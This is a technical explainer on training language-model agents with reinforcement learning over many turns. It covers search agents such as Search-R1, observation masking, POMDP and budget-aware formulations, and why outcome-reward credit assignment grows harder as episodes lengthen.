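# Reinforcement learning for language-model agents that reason before each action and work within a budget

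## How a language model is trained to act over many turns

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A chatbot draws tokens from those probabilities until it has a reply. An agent adds a second program that finds commands in the model's output (a search query, a click, a line of code), carries them out and appends the results to the text. The model then continues from there. Reinforcement learning improves such an agent by trial and error. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make the outputs in the better attempts more likely.

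Many agents write reasoning before every action. One cycle of reasoning, action and result is a turn, and the text that comes back from outside the model is an observation. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to success, failure or a limit. Turns use time and computing power, and sometimes cost money, so developers give each episode a budget.

### One episode, turn by turn

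*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine that returns Wikipedia passages. The opening prompt instructs the model to reason each time it receives new information, and then either search or answer. The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer in separate pairs of tags so that the surrounding program can distinguish queries from reasoning. One published episode begins with the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?"

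In the first turn, the model writes that it needs the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The observation is an encyclopedia passage that names Britney Spears. In the second turn, the model mentions Spears in its reasoning, searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", and receives a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It already has the answer, but in the third turn it writes that it still has to find out which city and state that is, searches for "McComb, Mississippi location", and receives a description of the town. In the fourth turn, it correctly answers "McComb, Mississippi". A model that the same team trained to reason without a search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

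Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. The sentence before it suggests otherwise, because the model wrote as though it lacked the answer, which was already in its context. The search used up a turn in either case.

Other tasks have the same structure. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models cross a small icy grid. The observation is the state of the grid, the action is a direction, and the model does not always move in the direction it chose.

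### Rollouts, rewards and updates

The model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in a given context. The context is the text the model sees when it writes. In the perfume episode, that is the whole history of what has happened so far, though some agents see only part of it. The program draws tokens at random according to the policy, so the same question leads to different episodes on different tries. In one episode, the model may search for the perfume first, while in another it may guess the singer and search for the wrong person. The full record of an episode is a trajectory, and a trajectory that the model generates in order to train on it is a rollout.

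The reward is a number assigned to the rollout. Jin and colleagues used about the simplest reward possible. The program extracts the final answer and checks whether it matches the reference answer exactly. Good queries and sound reasoning add nothing to the reward by themselves. A reward given only for the end result is called an outcome reward.

Suppose the model produces five rollouts for the perfume question and two of them end with the right answer. The training algorithm subtracts an expected score from each rollout's score. The difference is the advantage, which is positive for the two successes and negative for the three failures. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that every token the model wrote in a successful rollout becomes slightly more probable in the context where it appeared, and every token it wrote in a failed rollout becomes slightly less probable. The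 updated model generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats, 500 times in this case. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the other rollouts of the same task, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually uses a second network, called a critic.

The update uses only the text that the search engine returned and the final score, so the environment can be a website or a game that nobody could describe with equations. The model also doesn't need to be shown how to search. In the training run that Jin and colleagues describe for a 7-billion-parameter model, replies first became shorter as the model dropped filler words. After about 100 updates they grew longer again because the model had begun to search more often, and the reward rose as they did.

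The procedure is also crude because it reinforces every token the model wrote in a successful rollout, including those of a pointless third search. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model at four points of a Search-R1 training run and found that, as training went on, the model searched more after it had already retrieved the useful passage, even in episodes whose correct answer rested on a retrieved passage. One small model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is what one would expect when a wasted search carries no penalty and is reinforced whenever the rollout succeeds.

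### Which tokens the update counts

Only the query reaches the search engine, but the reasoning before it is trained too because it affects which query the model writes. The model generates both as one run of text, and the probability of the query depends on the words before it. For example, "Britney Spears birthplace" is an obvious continuation once the model has written that Britney Spears is the singer, but a very unlikely one after a line about Beyoncé. Training on the query alone would leave out the reasoning that made the query likely.

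*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this arrangement its usual form. It treated a thought as another kind of action. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context from which the model writes its next output. The model might use a thought to split the task into parts, pull a fact out of a long passage, or note that a plan has failed.

An outcome reward credits reasoning only through the result of the episode. It does not measure whether the reasoning is true or whether the action depended on it, so the reasoning can go wrong unnoticed. For example, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that trained reasoning can settle into a template that hardly changes with the input.

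By contrast, developers mask the tokens in observations, which means leaving them out of the loss (the quantity that an update tries to reduce). The model still reads these tokens. Without masking, an update would also raise the probability of the tokens in the Wikipedia passage about Spears in the middle of the rollout, which would train the model to write encyclopedia text. *R1-Searcher* (2025), another system for training search agents, explains that retrieved documents are observations, which the model is not supposed to generate.

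Masking has improved results in direct comparisons, though by widely varying amounts. On seven sets of questions, Jin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without it for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.3% and 26.2%. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one during training, reports a smaller gap on the same seven sets, 36.1% with masking and 34.5% without, and less stable training without the mask. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes the "retrieved" information itself, from memory, and masking that text still improved results, so masking cannot help only because the masked words come from somebody else. It may also help by concentrating the update on the tokens that decide what happens next, though this is a guess.

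### From imitation to trial and error

Imitation was the older and more obvious way to build such agents, and for some years it was unclear whether reinforcement learning was the best. In imitation, developers collect trajectories in which someone does the task well, then train the model to reproduce the actions token by token. This gives a signal at every step, whereas an outcome reward gives one number at the end. But somebody has to produce the trajectories, and the model never learns what happens after its own mistakes.

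*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model a text-only web browser and a short list of commands, including searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. The model issued commands without writing any reasoning first. At each step it was given a new summary of the browser's state instead of a growing transcript, so the summary was its only memory. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of around 15 minutes each, or about 1,500 hours of work. The team first trained the model to imitate these demonstrations, then trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward came at the end of each episode from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer.

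Reinforcement learning brought a modest gain, with human judges preferring the resulting model to the imitation model 58% of the time. Drawing 64 answers from the imitation model and keeping the one with the highest predicted score did better, at 68%. Nakano and colleagues report that careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of the gap they first saw, and they left reinforcement learning out of the systems in their final evaluation.

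ReAct, a year later, involved almost no training. Yao and colleagues gave a frozen model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, a few hand-written trajectories that alternated thoughts with actions, and let it continue in the same style. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% without the thoughts and 29.4% with reasoning but no searching. Those differences are small, but in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the prompted model beat earlier imitation and reinforcement-learning agents by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed that success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to interleaving thoughts with actions.

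That objection applies to prompting, but not necessarily to models trained on the format. Yao and colleagues also ran a small test of training. In PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct-style prompting gave the worst results of four styles, but ReAct gave the best results after the models were trained to imitate 3,000 trajectories with correct answers.

Early reinforcement-learning methods for multi-turn text tasks had to beat a simple baseline called filtered imitation, in which the model generates its own attempts, a program keeps the best ones, and the model trains to reproduce those. This is close to reinforcement learning, except that the model learns nothing from failed attempts. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) compared filtered imitation with several reinforcement-learning methods on tasks such as Twenty Questions and a simulated web shop, mostly using GPT-2,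 a very small model by later standards. Imitating the top tenth of attempts improved the model quickly at first, then stalled. The paper's own method, also called ArCHer, kept improving. It trains a critic to judge whole turns and reuses old attempts. Plain PPO needed more than 100,000 samples on Twenty Questions to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000.

Imitation is still used as a first stage of training. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small number of demonstrations speeds up the reinforcement learning that follows, which the agent still needs to handle tasks unlike the demonstrations.

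Work outside agent research changed the field's direction. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, produces long and effective reasoning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes each episode of that training as a single step, in which the model sees one prompt, writes one response and receives a score. An agent, by contrast, sees only part of a changing world, and some of its outputs alter that world or bring in new information. Jin and colleagues present Search-R1 as an extension of DeepSeek-R1's training method to this setting. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1%, against 27.6% for one trained the same way without search. Access to Wikipedia accounts for some of that gap, but a related model of the same size, already tuned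 to follow instructions, reached only 30.4% when given passages in its prompt without being trained on the task.

Training a model to give good single answers does not by itself teach it to work over several turns, and can even make it worse at this. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told models to try again after each wrong answer to a mathematics problem, up to five times. In about 70% of the problems it never solved, a model trained on single answers gave the same wrong answer all five times. Training on episodes that contained this feedback raised success over several turns by up to 14%. The feedback indicates only that the last answer was wrong, so the gain presumably comes from learning to take earlier turns into account.

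The search task is still the usual starting point for multi-turn training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this training, uses the cycle of thinking, searching, reading and answering to move from single-answer mathematics to agents, with the published Search-R1 model as the baseline to beat.

### What runs out, and what happens then

Developers usually limit turns, tool calls or tokens, often more than one at once. Where each turn contains one call, as in Search-R1, a limit on turns also limits calls. The limits can differ when a model may take several actions in a turn. Wang and colleagues, for example, allowed five turns and ten actions on the icy grid. Token limits may apply to a single turn, to the text a tool returns, or to the whole episode. Jin and colleagues combined a limit of four actions with 500 tokens per response, 500 for retrieved text and 4,096 overall. A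 budget can also be set in money. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), each tool has a price, and an episode that overspends scores zero regardless of how good its answer is.

What the model can learn depends partly on what the system does when the model reaches its action limit. WebGPT stopped browsing and asked the model to answer from the passages it had quoted, provided there was at least one, so partial work could still earn a reward. The procedure published for Search-R1 returns the text generated so far. A fourth search in the perfume episode would have used the last action and left no answer to score, and the update would have treated the two useful searches as part of a failure. Malformed commands count against the limit in both systems.

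A model can learn to stay within a limit early in training and unlearn it later. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* examined a Search-R1 run whose tests allowed five tool turns and 768 tokens per turn. The model's total output in episodes that ran out of turns fell from 10,303 tokens before training to 636 after 300 updates, then rose to 7,675 after 900. Most of those 7,675 tokens came from redundant searches.

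Search-R1 stops each episode after four actions, but its prompt does not mention this limit and reads "You can search as many times as you want". When the limit is fixed, a model could in principle learn to count its searches and answer in time. WebGPT's training instead drew the limit for each episode at random between 20 and 100 actions. When the limit varies like this, the model can use it to decide when to stop only if it appears in the context.

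## Formal models of thinking, memory and a limited budget

If an agent's budget varies, the budget has to appear in its context. This follows from a general rule about what information a policy needs, which researchers worked out for robots and control problems long before anyone trained language models as agents. The same mathematics also helps explain why an agent rewarded only for results should ever think before acting.

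### States, observations and memory

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For each state and action, the transition function gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function gives the expected reward. The Markov property is the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the current state therefore can't improve its predictions by remembering earlier states.

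The icy grid in the RAGEN experiments fits this model because each observation shows the whole grid, but most tasks for language agents don't. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action leads to a given state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building. If the robot chose its actions from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike. A search agent would have the same problem. By the fourth turn of the perfume episode, the latest observation describes a town in Mississippi and doesn't indicate that anyone asked about a singer.

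A smaller example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows what memory adds. A robot stands on one of four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three plain squares. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so it is on the first square with probability 0.10 and on the second or fourth with probability 0.45 each. It moves east again and sees another plain square, which raises the probability that it is on the fourth square, beyond the goal, to 0.74. The robot now has good reason to turn round, even though its second observation was the same as its first.

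This list of probabilities is a belief state. It contains all the information the history gives about the current state, so an agent that keeps it up to date can discard the history. Computing it requires the transition and observation functions, which nobody can write down for the web, so language agents use the history itself. Wang and Ammanabrolu model a text adventure game this way. After the action "go south", the observation "You are in front of a garden" describes only part of the game's state, so their policy takes the whole record of observations and actions as its input. This record preserves all the information but grows with every turn.

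### A token or a turn as the action

Applying these models to a language model requires deciding what counts as an action. In the token-level version, each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. In the turn-level version, the action is everything the model writes in a turn, including both reasoning and command, and the state is the history up to the latest observation. At the turn level, *SeeUPO* (2026) calls training on single answers a contextual bandit, while an agent's task remains a full MDP.

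Both versions assign the same probability to the same text, since the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They differ in what counts as a step, which matters, for example, if the training algorithm discounts future rewards by multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away keeps less than 1% of its value if each token is a step, but 97% if those tokens make up three turns and each turn is a step.

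In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to the token-level version because it mixes two kinds of transition. Within a turn, the next state is the old text plus one token. At the end of a turn, it also includes a block of text from the environment, which the model could not fully predict. They argue that the critic, the network that predicts future reward, ends up averaging the two. This would make the critic harder to train, but the token-level version is still a valid MDP because the definition does not require all transitions to be alike.

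The turn-level version is also limited, because it has no separate step for reasoning and so cannot represent the choice between thinking longer and acting now.

### Thinking as an action that leaves the world alone

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) model the choice between thinking and acting. Their thought MDP is an ordinary MDP with a second, internal state. At each step the agent sees the state of the world, s, and its own thought state, τ, and picks either an external action or a thought. An external action changes s but not τ, and may earn a reward. A thought changes only τ and earns no reward. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning text so far, or more exactly whatever text the scoring program ignores.

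Three assumptions carry the analysis:

- Each thought leads to one definite new thought state.
- Rewards are never negative. Otherwise an agent could think forever to put off a penalty.
- Some positive reward is within reach from every state.

Hanna and Corrado also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, and they discount thoughts and external actions at the same rate, γ.

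The first result is that an optimal policy in a thought MDP never thinks. If a policy thought for k steps before taking an external action, taking that action immediately would bring the same rewards k steps sooner, so the policy would not be optimal.

But no agent starts with an optimal policy, and thinking can help it reach one. The main theorem concerns policy iteration, a textbook procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step computes the current policy's value in every state, which is the discounted reward the policy will collect from there. The second step changes the policy to take the action in each state that has the highest value if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. If the current policy takes an external action in state s with thought state τ, and the second step replaces that action with a thought that leads to τ′, then by the theorem the current policy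 must have a higher value at (s, τ′) than at (s, τ).

The proof is short. The thought yields no reward and delays the agent by one step, so its value is γ times the value at (s, τ′). Because the procedure chose the thought, this must exceed the value of every external action, including the one the policy took before, whose value equals that of (s, τ). Since γ is below 1, the value at (s, τ′) must also exceed the value at (s, τ). The thought therefore improves the agent's behavior in the current state only, as a policy improvement step would, but without updating its parameters.

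Thinking can help only if the agent's policy already contains a better way of acting, because a thought only switches the agent from one way of acting to another. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the initial policy. In one illustration, an agent in a corridor of ten cells has two thought states. Under the initial policy, it walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, the agent first changes its thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer thinks when the goal is near, and after ten it never thinks.

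Something similar holds when the agent learns from samples. Hanna and Corrado show that, in tasks that reward only reaching a goal, thoughts can make success easier to find if the probability of having the helpful thought, times the chance of success after it, exceeds the chance of success without it. For instance, if an untrained agent succeeds 1% of the time without the thought and 20% with it, the agent needs to have the thought more than 5% of the time.

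Their evidence that language models meet the starting condition is weaker than it looks. They had eleven models add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate sums in the prompt. The sums raised every model's accuracy, in one 7-billion-parameter model from 5% to 96%. But the researchers supplied the correct sums, so the models had only the last addition left to do. The test shows that a good thought state raises the value of what follows, but it doesn't measure how often the models would reach one on their own.

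In a second experiment, the agent had to find the thoughts itself. A small network first learned to walk to either of two corners of a grid, depending on which of two symbols had appeared last. It then had to visit both corners in order, for a single reward at the end. Networks that could output the symbols themselves learned this much faster than networks that could not. A trained agent wrote the first symbol, walked to the first corner, wrote the second symbol and walked to the second corner. Networks that could not output symbols eventually began to learn the task too, because a few moves in one direction could trigger the same learned behavior.

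The theorem also implies that an agent should stop thinking when another thought would raise the value by less than the extra step of delay would lower it. With γ at 0.9, a thought has to raise the value by more than 11% to be worthwhile. With no discount (γ = 1), delay doesn't lower the value, so any improvement justifies another thought and a useless thought does no harm. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks also fails in that case. Developers who train language agents without discounting therefore need another way to end the thinking, such as a budget.

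### Deadlines and cut-offs

With a deadline, the best action depends on how much time is left. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent will generally act very differently on its last step than when it has many steps left. The time left is therefore part of the state, and an agent that cannot observe it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, use a game with two states to show why an agent may need to know how much time is left. The agent starts in the first state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state and receives a reward of −1 at every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left cannot follow this plan, and the best it can do in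 a game of more than one step is to stay in the first state.

A critic also learns inaccurate values if its input does not include the time. Critics usually learn by bootstrapping, where the target for a state is the reward just received plus the critic's own prediction for the next state. When time runs out, the target is the reward alone. Without the time as an input, the critic receives both targets for what looks like the same state and learns an inaccurate average. Methods that learn from complete episode scores avoid this error, but Pardo and colleagues point out that these methods cannot solve the jumping game without the time either.

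All of this applies to true deadlines, where the task ends at the limit. Often the limit exists only for training, because short episodes give more varied experience, and the finished agent will run for longer. In that case, the agent does not need to know how much time is left, and the critic should add its prediction for the state where the episode broke off, as though the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead gave it a true deadline and showed it the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which is the right policy only if the robot does not have to keep going.

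A turn limit for a language agent is a true deadline if users will run the agent under the same limit. It is artificial if developers stop training episodes at 20 turns to save computing power but users may let the agent run for 200. In that case, scoring every unfinished episode as a failure teaches the agent to avoid long tasks. PPO's critic could predict the missing result of an unfinished episode, but GRPO has no critic and so has nothing to use in its place.

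Pardo and colleagues note that the elapsed time is enough when a true deadline never varies, so the prompt does not need to state the deadline.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

A budget generalises the deadline. Let s be the state of the task and b the amount left to spend. The state becomes the pair (s, b). An action a changes s as before and also reduces the budget:

b′ = b − cost(a)

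The pair (s, b) has the Markov property even when the agent cannot tell from s alone which actions fit within the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, used this construction for safety limits in control problems. They applied a large fixed penalty whenever the budget fell below zero and proved, under mild conditions, that the best policy for the resulting problem needs only s and b as inputs. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms then apply unchanged.

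They also hid the remaining budget, b, from an agent balancing a double pendulum. The agent became overcautious, left much of the budget unspent and did its task worse. On a simpler pendulum, performance fell only slightly, because every episode began near the same position and the budget ran down similarly each time. A designer who tested only the simpler pendulum could wrongly conclude that the state doesn't need to include the remaining budget.

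Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, apply the pair to language agents. An action is the whole text of a turn, including the reasoning. It uses one unit of a turn budget, its length in tokens of a token budget, or the number of calls it makes of a call budget. Since the agent sees the task only through observations, the full model is a POMDP whose observations include b. A budget can also have several parts. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, keep one number for tool calls and another for tokens, and subtract from each separately.

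A budget gives the agent a reason to stop thinking only if thinking uses it up. In *One Policy, Any Budget* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), only searches use up the budget, and an agent that has spent it may still reason before it answers, so a separate length penalty has to limit thinking. Under a token budget, every thought lowers b. Thoughts therefore change the state, unlike in a thought MDP, and the agent should stop when another thought would help less than saving the tokens for later.

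A small example shows how to calculate what an agent gains from seeing b. The agent must answer a question, and its budget is either one turn or two, with equal probability. Looking something up takes one turn, and so does answering. The agent is right with probability 0.4 if it answers immediately and 0.9 if it looks something up first. If it has only one turn and uses it to look something up, it cannot answer and scores zero.

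| Policy | Success with one turn | Success with two turns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always look up first | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| Look up only with two turns | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Only an agent that sees the budget can follow the third policy. An agent that doesn't see it can reach at most 45%, because choosing at random between the first two policies gives between 40% and 45%. Memory doesn't help, because when the agent makes its one important decision, its history contains only the question, whichever budget it has. If the episode continues past the first turn, the agent can infer that it had two turns, but it has already made the decision. The loss depends on how often each budget occurs. If nine in ten episodes allowed two turns, an agent that sees the budget would reach 85% and one that doesn't would reach 81%.

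### Limits on average and limits on every episode

In the example, the budget applies to every episode. In the older and more common formulation, the constrained MDP, the aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected cost per episode below a threshold. This suits a developer who pays a monthly bill, but it allows individual episodes to exceed the threshold.

Suppose the question-answering agent is never cut off, and the only rule is that episodes may take 1.5 turns on average, the mean of the two budgets. An agent could then look things up when its budget is one turn and answer at once when its budget is two. It would average 1.5 turns and succeed 65% of the time, the same as the sensible policy in the table, but it would exceed its budget in every one-turn episode. Lamb and colleagues give this as their reason for handling each budget separately. When training pools the limits,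 a policy can exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying under generous ones.

Sootla and colleagues saw a version of this in the double pendulum. Two standard algorithms for constrained problems kept the average cost within the limit, but the cost varied widely from run to run. The agents put the task ahead of safety from some starting positions and safety ahead of the task from others.

A second drawback of a constrained MDP is that the threshold must be fixed before training. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, avoided this by using a budgeted MDP, in which a single policy takes the budget as an input. They tested it on a simulated car that gains time by overtaking in the oncoming lane, with the budget limiting the share of time it spends there. The policy did almost as well across the range of budgets as a set of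 policies trained separately for different trade-offs between speed and risk. With a budget of zero, however, the car still spent about a tenth of its time in the oncoming lane, which Carrara and colleagues attributed to approximations in the learning method.

Their state is also a pair of task state and budget, and Lamb and colleagues cite it as their model, but here the budget is a cap on the expected cost from that point on. The policy chooses the next cap along with each action, instead of subtracting what the agent has actually used. With a cap of 1.5 turns, such a policy could choose with equal probability between answering at once and looking something up. An agent with a hard limit on each episode needs the version that subtracts actual use.

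### What the models leave out

The largest omission is the finite context window, the maximum amount of text that a language model can take in at once. The case for conditioning on the history assumes that the agent can always read all of it. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) points out that in ordinary reasoning, the text so far has the Markov property but grows without bound, and a standard model's computation grows with the square of the text's length. A multi-turn agent's history also includes observations. Developers eventually have to drop part of the history or replace it with a summary (called compaction).

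The agent is then in the same position as the robot in the corridor. If two histories lead to the same shortened context, the policy must treat them alike, even if the agent should search again after one and answer after the other. In principle a short summary could be as good as the full history, because a belief state is such a summary. But a belief state is computed from known probabilities by a fixed formula, which guarantees that it keeps what matters. A summary written by a language model has no such guarantee, so experiments must test whether it does.

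The context window is also a kind of budget, but the costs described so far do not measure its use. Lamb and colleagues and Li, Deng and colleagues count the tokens that the model writes, while the window also fills with text returned by tools. In the search tasks of Sun and colleagues, retrieved documents make up most of the tokens. One could add the remaining space to the state as another number. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) allows an update rule in which the next budget depends on the next state, which is general enough to deduct space for long observations and restore it after a summary. However, the agent could not use this number to recover information that the summary left out.

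The models also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) drops this assumption. Its environment advances at fixed intervals, and an agent that has not yet decided takes a default action, usually doing nothing. Thinking longer then has a drawback even if tokens are not counted, because the situation may have changed by the time the agent acts. This matters for an agent that trades or books the last seat on a flight, but not for one that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

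Finally, a proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find it. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without a clock often do quite well when time limits are long or the observations happen to contain hints about the time. Conversely, writing the remaining budget into the context makes the 65% policy possible, but a language model can still fail to use that information.

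## Why learning from the final result gets harder as episodes lengthen

An outcome reward is a single number, whether the episode lasts two turns or two hundred. Longer episodes usually succeed less often, and they make it harder to work out which turns caused the result. Both problems appear in the formula for the update.

### The gradient of a whole episode

The goal of training is to maximise the expected reward J(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. J is the sum of every possible trajectory's reward R multiplied by its probability P. An update moves θ along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest.

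P is itself a product. It has one factor π(yₜ | cₜ) for each token the model wrote, which is the probability of token yₜ in the context cₜ, and one factor for each observation, which is the probability that the environment returned that text. Two steps turn this into something a program can compute. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P makes the gradient an average over rollouts, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

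∇J = E[ R × Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | cₜ) ]

E is the average over rollouts, and the sum runs over the tokens the model wrote. Observation tokens are masked because the environment's probabilities don't depend on θ, so these tokens contribute no terms to the gradient.

Each term ∇log π(yₜ | cₜ), called a score, is the direction that makes one token more probable. The same R multiplies every score. With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula would reinforce successes and ignore failures, so algorithms subtract a baseline from R, such as the expected reward. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. The average stays the same because raising the probability of one token lowers the others, so the scores of all the tokens the model could have written at that point, weighted by probability, average to zero.

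### PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO both generate a batch of rollouts with one version of the model and then make one or more updates from it. For multi-turn agents, Wang and colleagues, in the RAGEN experiments, maximise this objective with both algorithms:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢₜ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢₜ ]

- G is the number of rollouts. In GRPO they are all attempts at the same task.
- Lᵢ is the number of tokens that count in rollout i. With masking, these are the ones the model wrote.
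- Aᵢₜ is the advantage of token t in rollout i.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability of that token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated the rollout.
- ε limits the size of the update, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range.

At the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the earlier formula with A as the multiplier, apart from the division by length. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fall by 20% if its advantage is negative, before further change in that direction stops increasing the objective.

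GRPO computes one advantage per rollout:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose one of the failed rollouts had ten turns, and the model found the right documents in the first nine but misread a date in the tenth. Every token in that rollout gets −1, including those in the nine good turns. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that this problem gets worse as trajectories grow, because one reward has to supervise more turns.

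Good turns appear more often in successes than in failures, so the penalty on them cancels out over enough rollouts, but this can take many rollouts. If a good search raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the difference in success rates reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 rollouts with the search and 800 without it.

Dividing by Lᵢ adds its own bias. A failed rollout of 2,000 tokens spreads its −1 over four times as many tokens as a failed rollout of 500, so each token in the longer rollout gets a quarter of the penalty. Yin and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

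### When almost every attempt fails

If each of 50 turns succeeds with probability 0.98, and the task needs all of them, the episode succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 200 turns, the probability is below 2%.

GRPO works poorly when the success rate is 2%. In a group of 16 rollouts, all 16 fail about 72% of the time. The rewards are then identical, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A group would need 114 rollouts to have a 90% chance of containing at least one success. When a group of 16 contains exactly one success, that rollout gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. The update then depends heavily on a single trajectory, including any pointless turns it contains. PPO doesn't depend on groups, but a critic that correctly predicts a 2% chance of success gives each failure an advantage of only about −0.02, so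 PPO also learns mostly from the rare successes.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the episode, but neither has to be true. A search agent can often retry after a bad query, which makes the product too pessimistic. The product can also be far too optimistic. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next question. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.79% of single problems, which predicts 68.54% for chains of two and 56.75% for chains of three. It solved 35.06% and 20.07%. They attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Some of the gap may also come from the chaining itself, which puts computed numbers into questions written for other numbers.

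The same team analysed how this affects training. In their model, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of rollouts multiplied by the success rate. If the success rate falls exponentially with length, the batch has to grow exponentially to compensate. Training on short chains first and lengthening them in stages needs a batch that grows only in proportion to length, provided that the model masters each stage and doesn't forget the earlier ones. Their experimental results were consistent with this analysis: training only on chains of five lowered accuracy on such chains from 3.57% to 1.49%, while staged training raised it to 9.82%. However, the model produced each chain as a single long response, with no feedback from an environment between steps.

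### How the noise grows

Longer episodes also make the gradient estimate noisier, even when successes are common. Each token's score (the gradient of its log-probability) averages to zero given everything that came before it, so the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the sum of the scores to a random walk, with the final reward multiplying every step. If the tokens are similar, an episode four times as long has four times the variance, so estimating the gradient equally well takes about four times as many rollouts. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same roughly linear growth to argue for training by trying random changes to the parameters, which involves no sum of scores. It acknowledges that this method can also struggle with long episodes, because their results may become sparser or less informative.

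*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. This cannot happen when the reward is 0 or 1, because the variance of such a reward is at most 0.25, but the share of rollouts that succeed can shrink exponentially. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, rejects any universal rule based on the horizon alone, since the variance also depends on the baseline and on which trajectories the model produces. For example, a turn adds very little noise when the model assigns nearly all probability to one output.

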